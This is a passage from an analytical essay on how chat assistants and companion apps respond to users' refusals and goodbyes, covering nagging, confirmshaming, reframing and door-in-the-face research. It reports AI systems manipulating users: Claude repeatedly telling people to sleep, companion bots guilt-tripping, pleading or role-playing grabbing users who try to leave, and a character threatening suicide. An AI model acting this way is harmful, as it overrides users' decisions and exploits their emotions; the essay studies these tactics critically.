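If he replies that his doctor knows and is monitoring him, he is aware of the risk and the assistant should stop raising it. If he mentions two days later that his stools have turned black, which can be a sign of internal bleeding, his circumstances have changed and the assistant should urge him to get medical help at once. Similarly, the instructions that Willison examined have Claude give information about illicit drugs that could save a life, such as dangerous interactions, but decline to advise on doses.

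The test's result is least comfortable when a user has refused a crisis line. A woman writes that she has been having suicidal thoughts, the assistant gives her a helpline number, and she says no because she rang one last year and felt worse afterwards. Repeating the number at the end of every later reply tells her nothing new. It may also convince her that the assistant isn't taking in what she writes, and she may stop mentioning how she feels. But someone in a crisis may misjudge the danger, so her refusal can't carry quite as much weight as a refusal to buy something.

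Anthropic's instructions for Opus 5 have Claude put the wellbeing of a person in crisis ahead of the task, keep caring about it throughout the conversation, and respect people's ability to make informed decisions. They don't specify what to do when someone has already turned down a helpline. A sensible reading is that the person has refused a phone line, not all help. The assistant can ask whether they are safe right now and whether they would rather talk to a friend or a doctor. If they write something that suggests the danger has grown, the assistant should bring up emergency help again, whatever they said earlier. Clinicians might well set a lower threshold for bringing it up again, and they would be better placed to set it.

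The same instructions could produce nagging where the risk is slight. When someone asks about suicide for research or other purely factual purposes, Claude is supposed to end its answer with a note that the topic is sensitive and that it can help find support. A nurse writing a training talk might ask six such questions. If Claude follows the rule literally, she gets six notes, even if she explained her purpose after the first. The rule gives Claude a reason to make the offer but no guidance on when to stop, much like an operator's instruction to recommend the paid plan whenever savings come up.

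### One warning or a campaign

Some people will think this gives refusals too much weight. A doctor whose patient smokes brings it up more than once over the years. An assistant that drops every point as soon as the user objects could be negligent, and models may already tend to do this. Jadhav cites research that Anthropic published in 2023, in which human raters tended to prefer answers that agreed with them, and models trained on those preferences learned to agree. A rule about respecting refusals might make a sycophantic model give way even more often.

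This objection assumes that an assistant that stops proposing something after a refusal must also change its assessment of whether the proposal was a good idea. Only changing the assessment to please the user is sycophantic. An assistant can write that it would still make a backup, then delete the folder as instructed. If the user asks a week later whether she took a risk, the assistant should tell her that she did, rather than flatter her by deciding that backups were unnecessary.

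The first warning may give a user new information. By the fifth, the user knows all of it, and the message mainly adds the effort of refusing again. An assistant can therefore give one clear warning and still leave the decision to the user, but not if it keeps repeating the warning.

The warning does have to be clear, though. If her answer suggests she is thinking of a different folder, she hasn't really dismissed the warning yet, and the assistant should explain the problem again in other words. If we defined nagging by the number of messages, we would wrongly include this repeated explanation.

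The doctor example still has some force. People do sometimes quit smoking after years of being asked, and it would be hard to tell whether the repeated questions wore them down or happened to reach them when they were ready. Months pass between most appointments, and a patient's willingness can change in that time, so asking again is often fair. Someone who uses a chat assistant every day is less likely to have changed their mind since the day before. The test rules out raising the subject every six messages, but it can't settle whether raising it every six months is right.

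### Claude's bedtime reminders

In spring 2026, users noticed that Claude kept telling them to go to sleep. *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), published in Fortune in May, reported that hundreds of people had described this on Reddit over several months. Some got a simple suggestion to rest, and others got more personal messages, often several times. One reply told a user to go to sleep "for the THIRD time tonight". Some users found the messages thoughtful, but others found them annoying, partly because Claude was often wrong about the time. One user wrote that Claude often told them at about 8:30 in the morning to get some rest and carry on "in the morning".

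Someone who keeps working after an assistant tells her to go to bed has ignored the suggestion, and by the third time her preference is fairly plain, even if she never typed "no." Software can lose track of a refusal when it drops older messages. That probably doesn't explain the reply that counted its own reminders, because the model apparently still had the earlier ones, or at least a record of them, when it issued another.

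Sam McAllister, who works at Anthropic, responded on X that the behaviour was a "bit of a character tic" and that the company hoped to fix it in future models. Newswav's *Anthropic explains Claude's 'go to bed' messages as quirky AI trait* also describes it as a quirk rather than a feature Anthropic built in.

Some users suspected that Anthropic was trying to save computing power. The idea isn't absurd, since a subscriber who pays a flat fee costs the company less after logging off, and Newswav mentions that growing demand had caused several outages that year. Quiroz-Gutierrez thinks it unlikely, because Claude has no information about how much a person uses it and because Anthropic had just made a deal for a large amount of extra computing capacity. The first reason is weaker than it looks, since the model can see how long the current conversation is. Still, nobody has produced evidence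 of a plan to save money. Telling paying customers to go to bed in the morning would be an odd way to do that, runs against the usual commercial interest in keeping people on a product, and has no evident benefit for anyone.

The cause remains uncertain. Jan Liphardt, a bioengineering professor at Stanford, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the model may be repeating phrases that appeared in similar situations in its training text. Leo Derikiants, who runs an independent AI laboratory, suggested hidden instructions or a tendency to wrap up as a conversation nears the limit of what the model can take in. Both were guessing from outside Anthropic. McAllister's comment fits the training explanation somewhat better than hidden instructions, because Anthropic could have edited a faulty instruction the same day instead of waiting for a new model.

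That wait is typical of habits that come from training. Jadhav argues that only a new model changes them, whereas people can edit a phrase that someone wrote into the software. Complaints about Claude Code's constant "You're absolutely right!" faded after Anthropic released a new model in September 2025, although he can't prove that the release was the reason. But users were still reporting another phrase, "load-bearing", two releases after the model that made it notorious.

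Anthropic has released several models since McAllister's post, so it has had opportunities to fix the bedtime reminders. Its published instructions for Opus 5, dated July 2026, contain nothing about sleep or breaks, but that doesn't show whether the reminders have stopped. A correction made through training wouldn't appear in the instructions, and Willison found signs that Anthropic doesn't publish all of them.

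People were complaining about similar messages before ChatGPT existed. For *Computers as Bad Social Actors*, Alberts, Lyngs and Van Kleek (2023) surveyed 80 smartphone users in August 2022 about times when an automated system had spoken to them in a way they disliked. Eleven of them then kept a diary of irritating notifications for up to a week and took part in interviews and workshops. The researchers called one group of complaints "pushy", which covered giving orders, creating urgency and repetitive nagging. These complaints came from 26% of survey respondents and made up a fifth of the diary entries. Another group, "mothering", covered messages so concerned or helpful that people felt controlled. Only 8% of survey respondents described this, but it came up in six of the eleven interviews.

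One respondent who complained about mothering described a phone's bedtime reminder. The respondent wasn't sleepy but would "feel bad not to be ready to go to bed". Claude's messages are parental in the same way, and the repetition also makes them pushy. The percentages shouldn't carry much weight, because the study was small and the researchers set out to collect and understand bad experiences, not to measure how common they are. The explanations people gave are more useful. Many of the messages they disliked, such as a reminder to practise French, were meant to help them, and one interviewee said, "You can't make too many assumptions about their well-being on their behalf."

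Some of those assumptions were wrong. Another participant, who had just climbed a mountain for the first time and felt proud of it, got a notification about reaching 73% of a step goal. A suggestion to sleep at 8:30 in the morning fails in much the same way, because the system lacks the information about the person's day needed to make the suggestion appropriate. A better clock would fix the bedtime messages that come at breakfast, but it wouldn't help someone who is up at two in the morning by choice and has already seen the advice twice.

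Alberts and colleagues distinguish dark patterns from "anti-patterns", designs that cause trouble because their makers overlooked something. If Anthropic's account is right, the bedtime reminders look like an anti-pattern. But the researchers class mothering as a dark pattern, a term they apply regardless of the designer's intent.

Their participants were frustrated partly because they couldn't answer back. One described mothering as like "a parent you can't chat back to". Another said that with a friend there would at least be a conversation, whereas an app offers no way to say, "No, sorry, please just remind me and that's enough." A Claude user can type exactly that, so if the reminders continue, the assistant has disregarded a request that the app had no way to receive.

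## Confirmshaming and pressure on people who try to leave

Confirmshaming makes refusing unpleasant, so unlike nagging, which takes several requests, it can work in a single message. Websites usually put the shaming in the text people click to decline. MyMedic, which sells first-aid kits, labeled the refusal in one pop-up "No, I don't want to stay alive". To close the pop-up, customers had to click a false statement that made them look foolish.

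For *Dark Patterns at Scale*, Mathur, Acar and colleagues (2019) ran a program on about 11,000 shopping sites and found 1,818 dark patterns of all kinds. These included 169 cases of confirmshaming on 164 sites, or about 1.5% of the sites, according to *GUI vs CUI*, a diploma thesis at TU Wien (Balliu, 2026). The true share was probably higher, because the program checked only text and visited only a sample of each shop's product pages. Many of these messages begin with "No thanks", so software can find them by grouping similar phrases. But a chat assistant can shame someone in any words, and nobody has a comparable count for chat, partly because DarkBench left confirmshaming out.

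### When a speaker does the shaming

Some chatbots used confirmshaming before language models became common in customer service. Balliu describes a complaint about Modern Milkman, a British company that delivers milk in glass bottles. When customers tried to cancel, its chatbot sent them statistics about plastic waste and asked them to "keep fighting the good fight against nasty single-use plastics". The complaint is one of 69 that other researchers had collected, and only one or two involved confirmshaming.

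The milk chatbot appealed to a cause. A chatbot with a name and a personality can also claim that the user has hurt it, which a button can't do. Someone who clicks "No, I don't want to stay alive" may feel silly, but she has nobody to feel guilty towards, as she apparently does when a chatbot says it is hurt.

An assistant that remembers past conversations can use them to add to that guilt. The budgeting assistant might answer the woman's second refusal by writing that it had hoped she would trust its advice after four months of working on her savings together. This remark is about what she owes the assistant, whereas its earlier one was about her duty to her family. It would make no sense if she had first opened the program that morning.

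People can react this way without believing that a program has feelings. Balliu draws on the work of Nass and Moon, who found that people automatically apply social rules such as politeness to computers that give social cues. Michal Luria, one of the researchers behind the list of 37 chatbot patterns, told Karpas (2026) in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* that nearly all users realise they are talking to an AI, but that knowing this doesn't change how their brains respond.

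Balliu tested whether the same dark pattern feels worse in chat than on a web page. Twenty-two participants each looked at 16 still images of invented shops and services. The images showed four dark patterns, both on a web page and in a chat, with a neutral version of each for comparison. Participants rated their trust, frustration and comfort, among other things, on five-point scales.

The web example of confirmshaming was a fashion shop's pop-up with a prominent "Claim My Discount" button and a small one reading "No thanks, I'll pass on the savings". In the chat version, a customer tried to turn off a shopping assistant's recommendations. The assistant replied that it was really sorry to hear that, that the recommendations had saved her 23.50 the week before, and that most members found them useful, then asked whether she was sure.

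Balliu found no difference between the chatbot and the web page for confirmshaming, but did find differences for the other three patterns. Participants trusted the chatbot less than the web page when it obstructed a cancellation, which they described as rude, or hid costs, which they described as a betrayal. However, only 25% of participants spotted demands for unnecessary personal data in chat, compared with 74% on the web page, and some praised the chatbot for being helpful.

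So the thesis doesn't support the idea that shame gets worse simply because a chatbot delivers it. But with only 22 participants, the study could have missed a moderate difference, even though it detected a large one for obstruction. The chat message was also fairly mild, since the sum saved last week is arguably useful information that a customer could consider without feeling guilty. Most importantly, none of the participants had a history with the shopping assistant, so the study couldn't test whether a relationship makes the shame stronger.

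### Goodbyes on companion apps

That kind of history is most likely to build up on companion apps, which are sold for friendship, romance or emotional support. Their users also refuse by saying goodbye, which people rarely do on websites. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School studied these goodbyes with Zeliha Oğuz-Uğuralp and Ahmet Kaan-Uğuralp. According to Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), they found that 11% to 20% of users explicitly said goodbye before leaving, depending on the data set. On some apps, more than half did so after longer conversations. De Freitas pointed out that a goodbye clearly signals that a user is about to leave, and that a company that earns money from engagement will be tempted to use that signal.

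The team then examined 1,200 replies to goodbyes, 200 from each of six apps. To get each reply, they opened a new conversation, exchanged four messages with the companion and sent a farewell from a prepared list, such as "I think I'll log off now". Two people classified the replies. They counted a reply as manipulative if it used at least one of six tactics, which ranged from hinting at a treat to refusing to let the user go.

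PolyBuzz replied manipulatively to 59% of the farewells, Talkie to 57%, Replika to 31%, Character.ai to 26.5% and Chai to 13.5%. Flourish, a mental health and wellbeing app, never did. The headline figure of 37% is the average for the first five, and including Flourish would lower it to 31%. An earlier version of the paper gave 43%. The later version still has "nearly half" in its closing discussion, which doesn't match its results.

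The researchers describe these as real farewells, but they staged the conversations and no customers were leaving. Still, the apps pressed strangers to stay after only four exchanges, so this behaviour doesn't depend on a long relationship. Its source is less clear. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to popular characters picked at random, and Character.ai lets users write their own characters. A possessive reply might come from a character's description rather than from anything the company wrote. But the company still chooses which characters to show people, and the results for Flourish show that an app can let people leave.

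### What a 14-fold increase means

Three experiments followed, with about 3,300 American adults in total. In the first, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion chatbot the researchers had built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The software then had them send a goodbye, and Jessie answered with one of six randomly assigned replies. Participants could then end the conversation or continue for up to ten more minutes.

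The table combines results from the audit and this experiment. The shares in the third column add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies used two tactics.

| Reply to the goodbye | Example | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average messages sent afterwards | Average seconds spent afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | "Goodbye and take care." | – | 0.23 | 16 |
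| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 43 |
| Hurt at being left | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% | 0.93 | 42 |
| Demanding an answer | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 1.46 | 55 |
| Hinting at something to come | "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 16% | 3.60 | 98 |
| Physical restraint | Grabbing the user's arm, with the words "No, you're not going" | 13% | 1.59 | 63 |
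| Ignoring the goodbye | Carrying on as if the user had not sent it | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |

The Harvard Gazette reports that all six tactics kept people on the platform longer, but the experiment tested only five of them. Those five did produce more messages, words and time than the plain goodbye.

The often-quoted 14-fold increase refers to messages people sent after the goodbye. Those who got a plain goodbye sent 0.23 on average, so most sent nothing, while those who got the hint of something to come sent 3.60. That is nearly 16 times as many, and the figure of 14 appears to count only the increase, rounded down. The multiple is large mainly because the starting figure is close to zero. In absolute terms, people who got the hint sent about three more messages and stayed 82 seconds longer.

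At least one of those extra messages is more or less built into the tactic, because people have to write back to hear the "one more thing". Jessie could also keep pressing after its first reply, and one participant went on to receive "Don't I matter to you at all?" and "I fear being left alone again". The figures therefore cover everything that followed the first reply, including any further pressure, rather than the effect of a single sentence.

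Participants also said goodbye because the software told them that their required time was up and gave them three farewells to choose from, not because they had decided to leave. Someone with a train to catch might be harder to delay than a paid participant with ten spare minutes, while someone who has confided in the same companion for a year might be much easier to delay.

### Curiosity, anger and second goodbyes

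To see why people stayed, the researchers asked how they had felt just after Jessie's reply and checked which feelings statistically accounted for the extra activity. Curiosity accounted for part of the hint's effect. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages and words in all five groups, but not why they spent more time. This pattern fits short bursts of correcting or scolding the chatbot. Enjoyment explained none of the increases.

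Guilt didn't explain any of them either, even when Jessie wrote "I exist solely for you, remember?" That line is the closest of the five to a guilt trip, and it still drew four times as many messages as the plain goodbye. The researchers had doubted that guilt would play much of a role, since people mostly feel it towards someone they are close to, and 15 minutes is too short to get very close to Jessie. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether guilt works in an established relationship. These explanations are also less certain than the effects, because participants described their feelings only after the conversation had ended, and someone who had just spent a minute arguing with a chatbot might remember being angrier than they were at first.

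The evidence on curiosity is firmer. A second experiment, with 1,160 people, compared the hint with a plain goodbye after either five or 15 minutes of chat. The hint raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale and left enjoyment almost unchanged. It worked as well after five minutes as after 15. Staying without extra enjoyment doesn't prove manipulation, since a person may want to hear something important that she won't enjoy, but Jessie had nothing in particular to tell anyone.

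The researchers also read 250 of the conversations in which people answered a manipulative reply. Three quarters of these people said again that they were leaving. An app that measures engagement by counting messages would record these repeated refusals as a success.

About 43% of participants wrote something courteous, and one reassured Jessie, "You have been more than enough." Even after Jessie role-played grabbing them by the arm, some offered to come back later, and one gave a time and time zone. Others were less patient, and one told Jessie, "you're going to stop existing lol."

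Recognising the tactic may help people resist at least one kind of pressure. In an announcement for an August 2026 talk by De Freitas, HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026) reports a newer finding that curiosity is less likely to keep people in a conversation when they perceive an intention to manipulate them. This is more encouraging than the earlier studies in which users noticed manipulative designs but still reported being influenced. The finding makes sense for curiosity in particular, because a teaser loses much of its appeal once the reader suspects there is nothing behind it. People may still feel guilty, however, even when they know exactly why the companion wrote what it did.

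### The cost to the company

In the last experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange in which a user said goodbye to a fictional companion app called Companiona and it replied in one of the same ways. They then rated how likely they would be to stop using the app, again on a 100-point scale.

Intention to quit averaged 46 after a neutral reply, 74 when the companion grabbed the user's arm, 70 when it claimed to be hurt and 60 when it demanded an answer. The averages for "You're leaving already?" (48) and the hint of something to come (43) did not differ reliably from the average for the neutral reply. People's willingness to warn others about the app followed the same order.

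The hint ("one more thing") held people longest and seemed to have no downside for the company, whereas the open guilt trip ("I exist solely for you") held them for less time and made more of them want to leave for good. A company that took these results at face value would keep the hint and drop the guilt trip. De Freitas told Karpas that people are not very good at detecting manipulation when a chatbot uses the fear of missing out. But participants in this experiment rated the hint as more manipulative than the neutral reply, so perhaps they noticed the trick and didn't much mind it.

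The neutral reply in this experiment was "Okay. That's all for now", which is rather curt for a companion and may have put some people off. The hint might have looked worse next to a warmer goodbye. Participants were also reporting their intentions towards an app that doesn't exist. People attached to a real companion would lose more by leaving, so they may put up with behaviour that people without that attachment find repellent.

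### Leaving after months together

Chen and Hiniker (2026) studied longer relationships in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*. They interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in a romantic relationship with an AI. Thirteen of them also shared screenshots of their conversations in a diary study. Most of the relationships had lasted at least three months, and some had lasted more than a year.

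One woman decided to delete her companion app after an exam because she no longer needed its support. The farewell conversation made her "second-guess everything" and wonder whether to keep the app. When she logged in several years later to look up her chat history for the study, the companion wrote that it had missed her.

Another participant tried to end a relationship with a character that had become possessive. It had criticised her dress and told her not to wear it to a party. The character replied that it would kill itself if she left. She knew it wasn't a real person, but the threat frightened her, and she told the researchers she was scared to try an AI relationship again.

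Some companions also ignored refusals in the middle of a relationship. One woman told hers that she disliked how it turned every topic towards sex, and when they argued about it, it said this was simply part of its nature. The woman whose character threatened suicide had earlier told it to stop making sexual remarks. It apologised and then started again. In these cases the companion proposed again what the user had refused and gave an emotional justification, combining nagging with confirmshaming.

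Chen and Hiniker call such behaviour "relationship-based deceptive patterns". They define these as interface patterns that "exploit the human impulse to build and tend relationships" so that users act in the product's interests rather than their own, and they count confirmshaming on websites as an early example. The definition fits messages in which somebody seems disappointed, as with the milk chatbot, but it fits the first-aid button less well, since a person can be ashamed of looking foolish without having a relationship to protect.

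The definition is also hard to apply because it refers to the product's interests. The clearest example in the study comes from a woman whose companion picked arguments and then blocked her until she won it back. The arguments quickly used up her free messages for the day, and then she had to pay for more. The suicide threat is much harder to connect to anybody's profit. Another user had written that character, basing it on a figure from a book who had a mental illness. Its behaviour put a customer off companions altogether. Chen and Hiniker conclude that companions are "designed to hold on tightly", but conversations alone can't show that anyone designed them that way.

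The study's 16 participants are enough to show that these things happen, what the companions write and how it feels to receive it. A single well-described threat is enough to establish that an app's safeguards failed, but the study can't show how common such threats are or whether they keep people from leaving. A few participants had already posted publicly about their relationships, and everyone chose which parts of their conversations to share, so dramatic episodes may be overrepresented, and private ones could just as easily be missing.

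These users were able to leave, and six of the 16 relationships had ended by the time of the study. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), a companion paper, describes participants who drifted away once they no longer had a reason for the relationship. One no longer needed his companion after his exams, and another, who had started using the app to get over a breakup, deleted it about two months later. The plea to stay apparently has limited effect on people who no longer need what the companion offers.

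### "I'll miss you" in a story the user chose

A user who sets up a romance with a fictional character presumably wants it to act like a romantic partner. If she logs off and the character answers, "I'll miss you. Sleep well," she has got what she asked for. A flat "Goodbye" might even spoil the story. De Freitas and his colleagues counted a reply as manipulative if it implied that leaving hurts the chatbot, and a strict reader could count "I'll miss you" as manipulative by that standard.

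I think most users would find it too strict to object to a message that accepts the goodbye and asks for nothing in return. "I'll miss you, can't you stay a bit longer?" is different because the user has to refuse a second time. If she does and the character pleads again, it is also nagging her, even if the lines suit the character.

A user who asks for a jealous lover has agreed to jealousy in the story, but that agreement doesn't cover her real decision to go to bed. She may also not know what she has agreed to. The woman whose character threatened suicide hadn't read the book it came from, and the character had seemed like a gentleman at first. Even someone who chose a possessive character on purpose can change her mind, and "Stop. Don't do that" should then outweigh the character's description.

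From text alone, the software may not be able to tell whether a goodbye is part of the story. "I'm leaving" could be a line in a fictional quarrel that the user wants to continue. "I'm going to log off now" is much clearer, and most of the farewells quoted from the audit were of that kind. When the wording is ambiguous, the character could reply in a way that lets the user continue the scene but doesn't ask her to. If the user repeats that she is going, the software should treat it as a real goodbye.

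A companion's pleas can put pressure even on users who know it is fictional. One man in Chen and Hiniker's study knew that his companion was virtual but still felt that she existed, and her wish to cook for him moved him deeply. He seems to have valued that feeling, but the same attachment would make it harder for him to refuse if she begged him to stay. That is a good reason to allow affection in these stories and still be strict about how companions respond when users try to leave.

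### From companions to general assistants

De Freitas and his colleagues audited only companion apps, so their 37% figure can't serve as an estimate for ChatGPT or Claude, let alone for a budgeting tool. A company that sells companionship has reasons to make its characters seem needy, unlike a company that sells spreadsheets.

The two kinds of product overlap somewhat, however. Six of the 16 people in Chen and Hiniker's study had their relationship with a general assistant, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. One man told his ChatGPT companion that he was tired of studying and asked how it was. It replied that his remark had made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he immediately asked what was worrying it. So a general assistant can pressure users this way when it plays a partner, but the example doesn't show that it would do the same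 to someone with an ordinary question, such as one about an electricity bill.

The experiments on people may apply to assistants better than the audit does. Jessie's users were strangers who had talked to it for 15 minutes at most, yet many were polite to it and curious about what it would say. An assistant could exploit that politeness and curiosity without any romance. For example, it could end an answer about a tax return by saying that most people overlook one deduction, without naming it. If the deduction matters, the assistant should include it in the answer.

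A guilt trip is harder to transfer to an ordinary assistant, because most people would find it absurd if a budgeting tool claimed to exist solely for them. A reply that mentions four months of work together is more plausible, since it needs only a stored history and a hint of disappointment. Nobody has yet measured whether such a remark changes what people do. A researcher could test this by making the same offer to long-standing users of an ordinary assistant and, after they decline, randomly varying whether the reply mentions their shared history.

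## Reframing: the declined option in other words

Reframing can hide from a user that the assistant is offering the option she already declined, so her earlier answer no longer seems to apply. A user who gives in to a guilt trip, by contrast, still knows what the assistant wants her to accept.

An assistant may also have honest reasons to describe an option again, since people often refuse things they have misunderstood. One way to tell clarification from reframing is to imagine telling the user, "This is the option you already declined." If she would recognise it and see no new reason to choose it, the assistant has reframed it. The woman with the budgeting assistant would recognise "Savings Guard" as the paid plan at the same price and see no new reason to choose it.

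This test depends on what would happen to the user and what she cares about, not on the wording. Two descriptions with no words in common can mean the same charge on her card. A proposal can be new even if it changes only the detail she objected to. Outsiders often have to guess at her reasons, but a researcher could run the test on real people by showing them both descriptions side by side and asking whether they would still accept.

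### Forms of reframing in conversation

The simplest form of reframing gives the same action a new label. Suppose a man tells his chat assistant at work not to share his calendar with colleagues. The next day it asks, "Shall I switch on Team Availability, so people know when to reach you?" He answers, "Sure," and his colleagues can now see his calendar. Relabeling can also happen when the new label doesn't promote the action and nobody gains from it, as when a coding assistant brings back a rejected change as a "carry-forward".

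The assistant may instead offer a smaller version of what the user declined. A woman declines a year's subscription to a language course, and the assistant replies, "No problem. How about just one month?" She agrees. If the subscription ends after that month, she has bought something different, which may suit her better. If it renews until she cancels, she may end up paying monthly for the full year she refused.

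An assistant can offer a choice in which every option includes the action the user declined. A job applicant tells a writing assistant not to mention the year he spent out of work. It drafts his cover letter and asks, "Would you like to address the gap in the opening paragraph or towards the end?" He replies, "Towards the end, I suppose." He would have had to reject the question to keep to his decision.

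Some questions assume the user has agreed to something they declined. A woman planning a party says she doesn't want to invite her former boss, Martin. Later the assistant asks, "What time should I tell Martin to arrive?" She is busy and types, "Seven." She has only answered a question about the time, but the assistant can now treat her answer as agreement to invite him.

A chat user can still type her own refusal, but she has to notice that "no" wasn't offered and then find words for it. Having the words seems to help. In the first experiment of *Giving people the words to say no leads them to feel freer*, people who learned how to refuse a request felt freer to say no (an average rating of 4.71) than people who learned only that they had the right to (4.25). Fewer of them complied, 70% against 80%, but that difference could easily be chance. Adding "or leave it out" to the cover-letter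 question would probably make the applicant more comfortable, whether or not it changed his answer.

The last form uses selective facts. A man turns down a fixed-price electricity contract because of its exit fee. A week later the assistant writes, "There's a tariff that would protect you from price rises all winter." He replies, "That sounds better than the last one," but it is the same contract. The assistant's sentence is true, and in another conversation it would be ordinary selective framing, which Joshi and colleagues list among their chat patterns. Here it becomes reframing because it leaves out the exit fee, which was his reason for refusing.

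Most of these forms work only if the user doesn't recognise the option or isn't paying attention, but offering a smaller version of what she declined can work even when she knows exactly what she refused and what the assistant is offering instead.

### Why people agree to less after refusing more

Psychologists call this the "door-in-the-face" technique, after the door a householder slams on a salesperson. In experiments Robert Cialdini and colleagues published in 1975, researchers stopped students on campus and asked them to take a group of young offenders on a two-hour trip to the zoo. Some of the students had first refused a much larger request, to work with one young offender for two hours a week for at least two years.

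Genschow, Westfal and colleagues (2021), in *Does social psychology persist over half a century*, repeated one of these experiments. Oliver Genschow describes the work in SPSP's *Do Social Psychology Findings Persist Over Time*, an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. Many findings in the field had failed when other researchers repeated them, and few people had tried the older classics, which take a lot of trained staff. His team approached 410 people at the University of Cologne with the same questions. A table from their paper, excerpted on the annotation site Hypothesis (2021), gives the share who agreed to the zoo trip:

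| What people heard before the zoo request | Original, 1975 | Cologne |
|---|---|---|
| The two-year request, which they refused | 54.1% | 51.3% |
| No other request | 33.3% | 37.9% |
| A request for a similarly small favour | 33.3% | 29.6% |

The original experiment had only 72 students in three groups, so the gap between 54% and 33% is a difference of about five people. The Cologne gap is smaller, at 13 percentage points, but it is based on far more people and is better evidence.

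The last row is the most useful for understanding reframing because it shows that a second request gained nothing just from being second. People who first heard another small request were no more willing to go to the zoo, while those who first heard a larger one were. "Savings Guard" costs the same as the plan the woman refused, so it offers her no concession and depends on her not recognising it. The company could make the same plan look like a concession by first offering a more expensive one that it expected her to refuse.

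Cialdini explained the effect by reciprocity, the expectation that people repay what others give them. This expectation is useful in ordinary life because people can share things more safely if they trust others to repay them. According to the Program on Negotiation's *The Door in the Face Technique*, he argued that someone who hears the asker back down sees a concession and feels bound to return it. In this situation, the person can return it only by saying yes.

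A rival explanation, that two hours simply seems short next to two years, fits poorly with another of the 1975 experiments, described in *Would You Help Me Voluntarily for the Next Two Years* (Büttner, Gutzmann and colleagues, 2023). When a different person made the second, smaller request, only about 11% agreed, compared with 32% of people who had heard the small request alone. That drop could be chance, but there was no sign of the usual increase, even though two hours is just as short whoever asks.

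Reciprocity does not easily explain some other results. Terrier, Joule and Marfaing (2011), in *Requester's Acceptance and Non-Acceptance of the Refusal of the Initial Request*, point to earlier work in which larger concessions did not produce larger effects, and in which people saw the situation as helping rather than bargaining. They also ran their own experiment with 168 women at the University of Provence. The asker, who claimed to volunteer for a charity, requested help on a single Saturday. Of the women who heard only that request, 28.6% agreed, compared with 52.4% of those who had first refused to help every weekend for a year.

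Two more groups heard the same requests with one extra remark. When the asker mentioned understanding that some people can't accept, agreement to the Saturday request fell to 31.0%. When the asker said this was hard to understand, it rose to 73.8%. The asker reduced the request by the same amount each time, so a duty to return concessions can't be the whole explanation. Terrier and colleagues think that refusing creates tension, through guilt or worry about looking selfish, and that agreeing to something smaller relieves it.

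If the same holds in chat, an assistant that treats a refusal as reasonable may remove most of the pressure from a smaller offer that follows. One that seems puzzled by the refusal would combine reframing with confirmshaming. However, the charity's asker made these remarks before people refused, while an assistant would usually make them afterwards.

The door-in-the-face technique usually has a modest effect. *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* (2025) found a correlation of .14 between the technique and saying yes across 89 comparisons, and .08 between the technique and actually doing what was asked across 53. If about half of all the people in a study agree, those correlations correspond to gaps of roughly 14 and 8 percentage points between the groups with and without the technique, so the Cologne result is close to average.

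A person who agrees in a corridor to give up a Saturday can still stay at home, which may be why the effect on behaviour is smaller. A chat assistant can act on a yes immediately, so "All right, one month" may be enough to start the subscription. However, the earlier studies that Terrier and colleagues summarise found that the technique weakens when it serves private interests and works when people meet face to face for a good cause, and a company selling a language course through a chat window meets neither condition.

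### When a machine does the asking

Büttner and colleagues tried the technique with a humanoid robot in a pedestrian zone in Goslar, Germany, and knew of no earlier test with a robot. The robot followed a fixed script and asked 102 passers-by to help introduce international students to German culture. It asked one group only to help at a two-hour event. It first asked the other group to help every week for two years, then made the two-hour request to those who refused.

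Of the 53 people who heard the large request, 13 accepted it. Another nine agreed to the small request (a single event), so 41.5% agreed to one or the other, compared with 51.0% of the people who heard only the small request. That difference could be due to chance. Earlier studies left out anyone who accepted the large request. Doing the same here makes the technique seem to backfire, with 22.5% agreeing to the small request instead of 51.0%, but it also removes the most willing quarter of one group and nobody from the other.

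The experiment therefore provides no evidence that the technique works for a robot, and little evidence that it fails. Several participants said afterwards that they had answered yes or no arbitrarily, only to test the speech recognition. They had no history with the robot and didn't expect anyone to hold them to a promise.

People do respond to other kinds of pressure from machines. *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* reports an experiment in which a coach urged participants several times to keep practising a tedious-sounding visual search task after they asked to stop. They went along with a robot coach for up to 11 minutes, though less than with a human coach. Büttner and colleagues also describe an experiment by B. J. Fogg in which people spent more time helping a computer agent if it had been useful to them earlier.

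Fogg's result may matter more for chat assistants than the result from the robot study. An assistant gives up nothing when it switches from offering an annual plan to a monthly one, and most users know this. But it has often just answered their question, and they may feel they owe it something in return. A company could separate the effect of the apparent concession from the effect of the help by giving two random groups of users the same amount of help, then offering the monthly plan to one group straight away and to the other only after they had declined the annual plan.

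### What people notice in a manipulative reply

Users can at least see a smaller offer, but the effect of a new label or selective facts depends largely on whether they can tell that a helpful-looking reply is steering them. *The Siren Song of LLMs* examined this in interviews with 34 people aged 18 to 29, most of whom used a language model at least several times a week.

Each participant read 11 short scenarios, each with two replies to the same message, only one of which contained a dark pattern. In one scenario, a user asks which colour of light would help them fall asleep, and the manipulative reply adds two night lights, with prices, to its advice. In another, a user has stopped taking medication and feels spiritually awakened. The manipulative reply praises the decision, while the neutral one urges the user to talk to a doctor. Participants didn't know that one reply in each pair was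 meant to be manipulative, but the interviewer asked about each pair whether anything seemed manipulative or deceptive.

They noticed it most easily when the reply broke an obvious rule or promoted a product. Thirty-one of the 34 spotted the night lights, and 29 objected to a chatbot that posed as a licensed counsellor. Other clues were one-sided politics, invented references, prying questions and answers so long that they got in the way. But only 19 noticed the padding in a coding answer, and 17 noticed excessive flattery.

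*The Siren Song of LLMs* gives two conflicting totals for recognition, 310 of the 374 comparisons (83%) and an average of about 7.5 out of 11 scenarios per person (about 68%). The interviewer explained the pattern to anyone who had seen nothing wrong, so the higher total may include people who recognised it only after the explanation. If so, the difference suggests that a short explanation makes a fair number of people see a reply differently.

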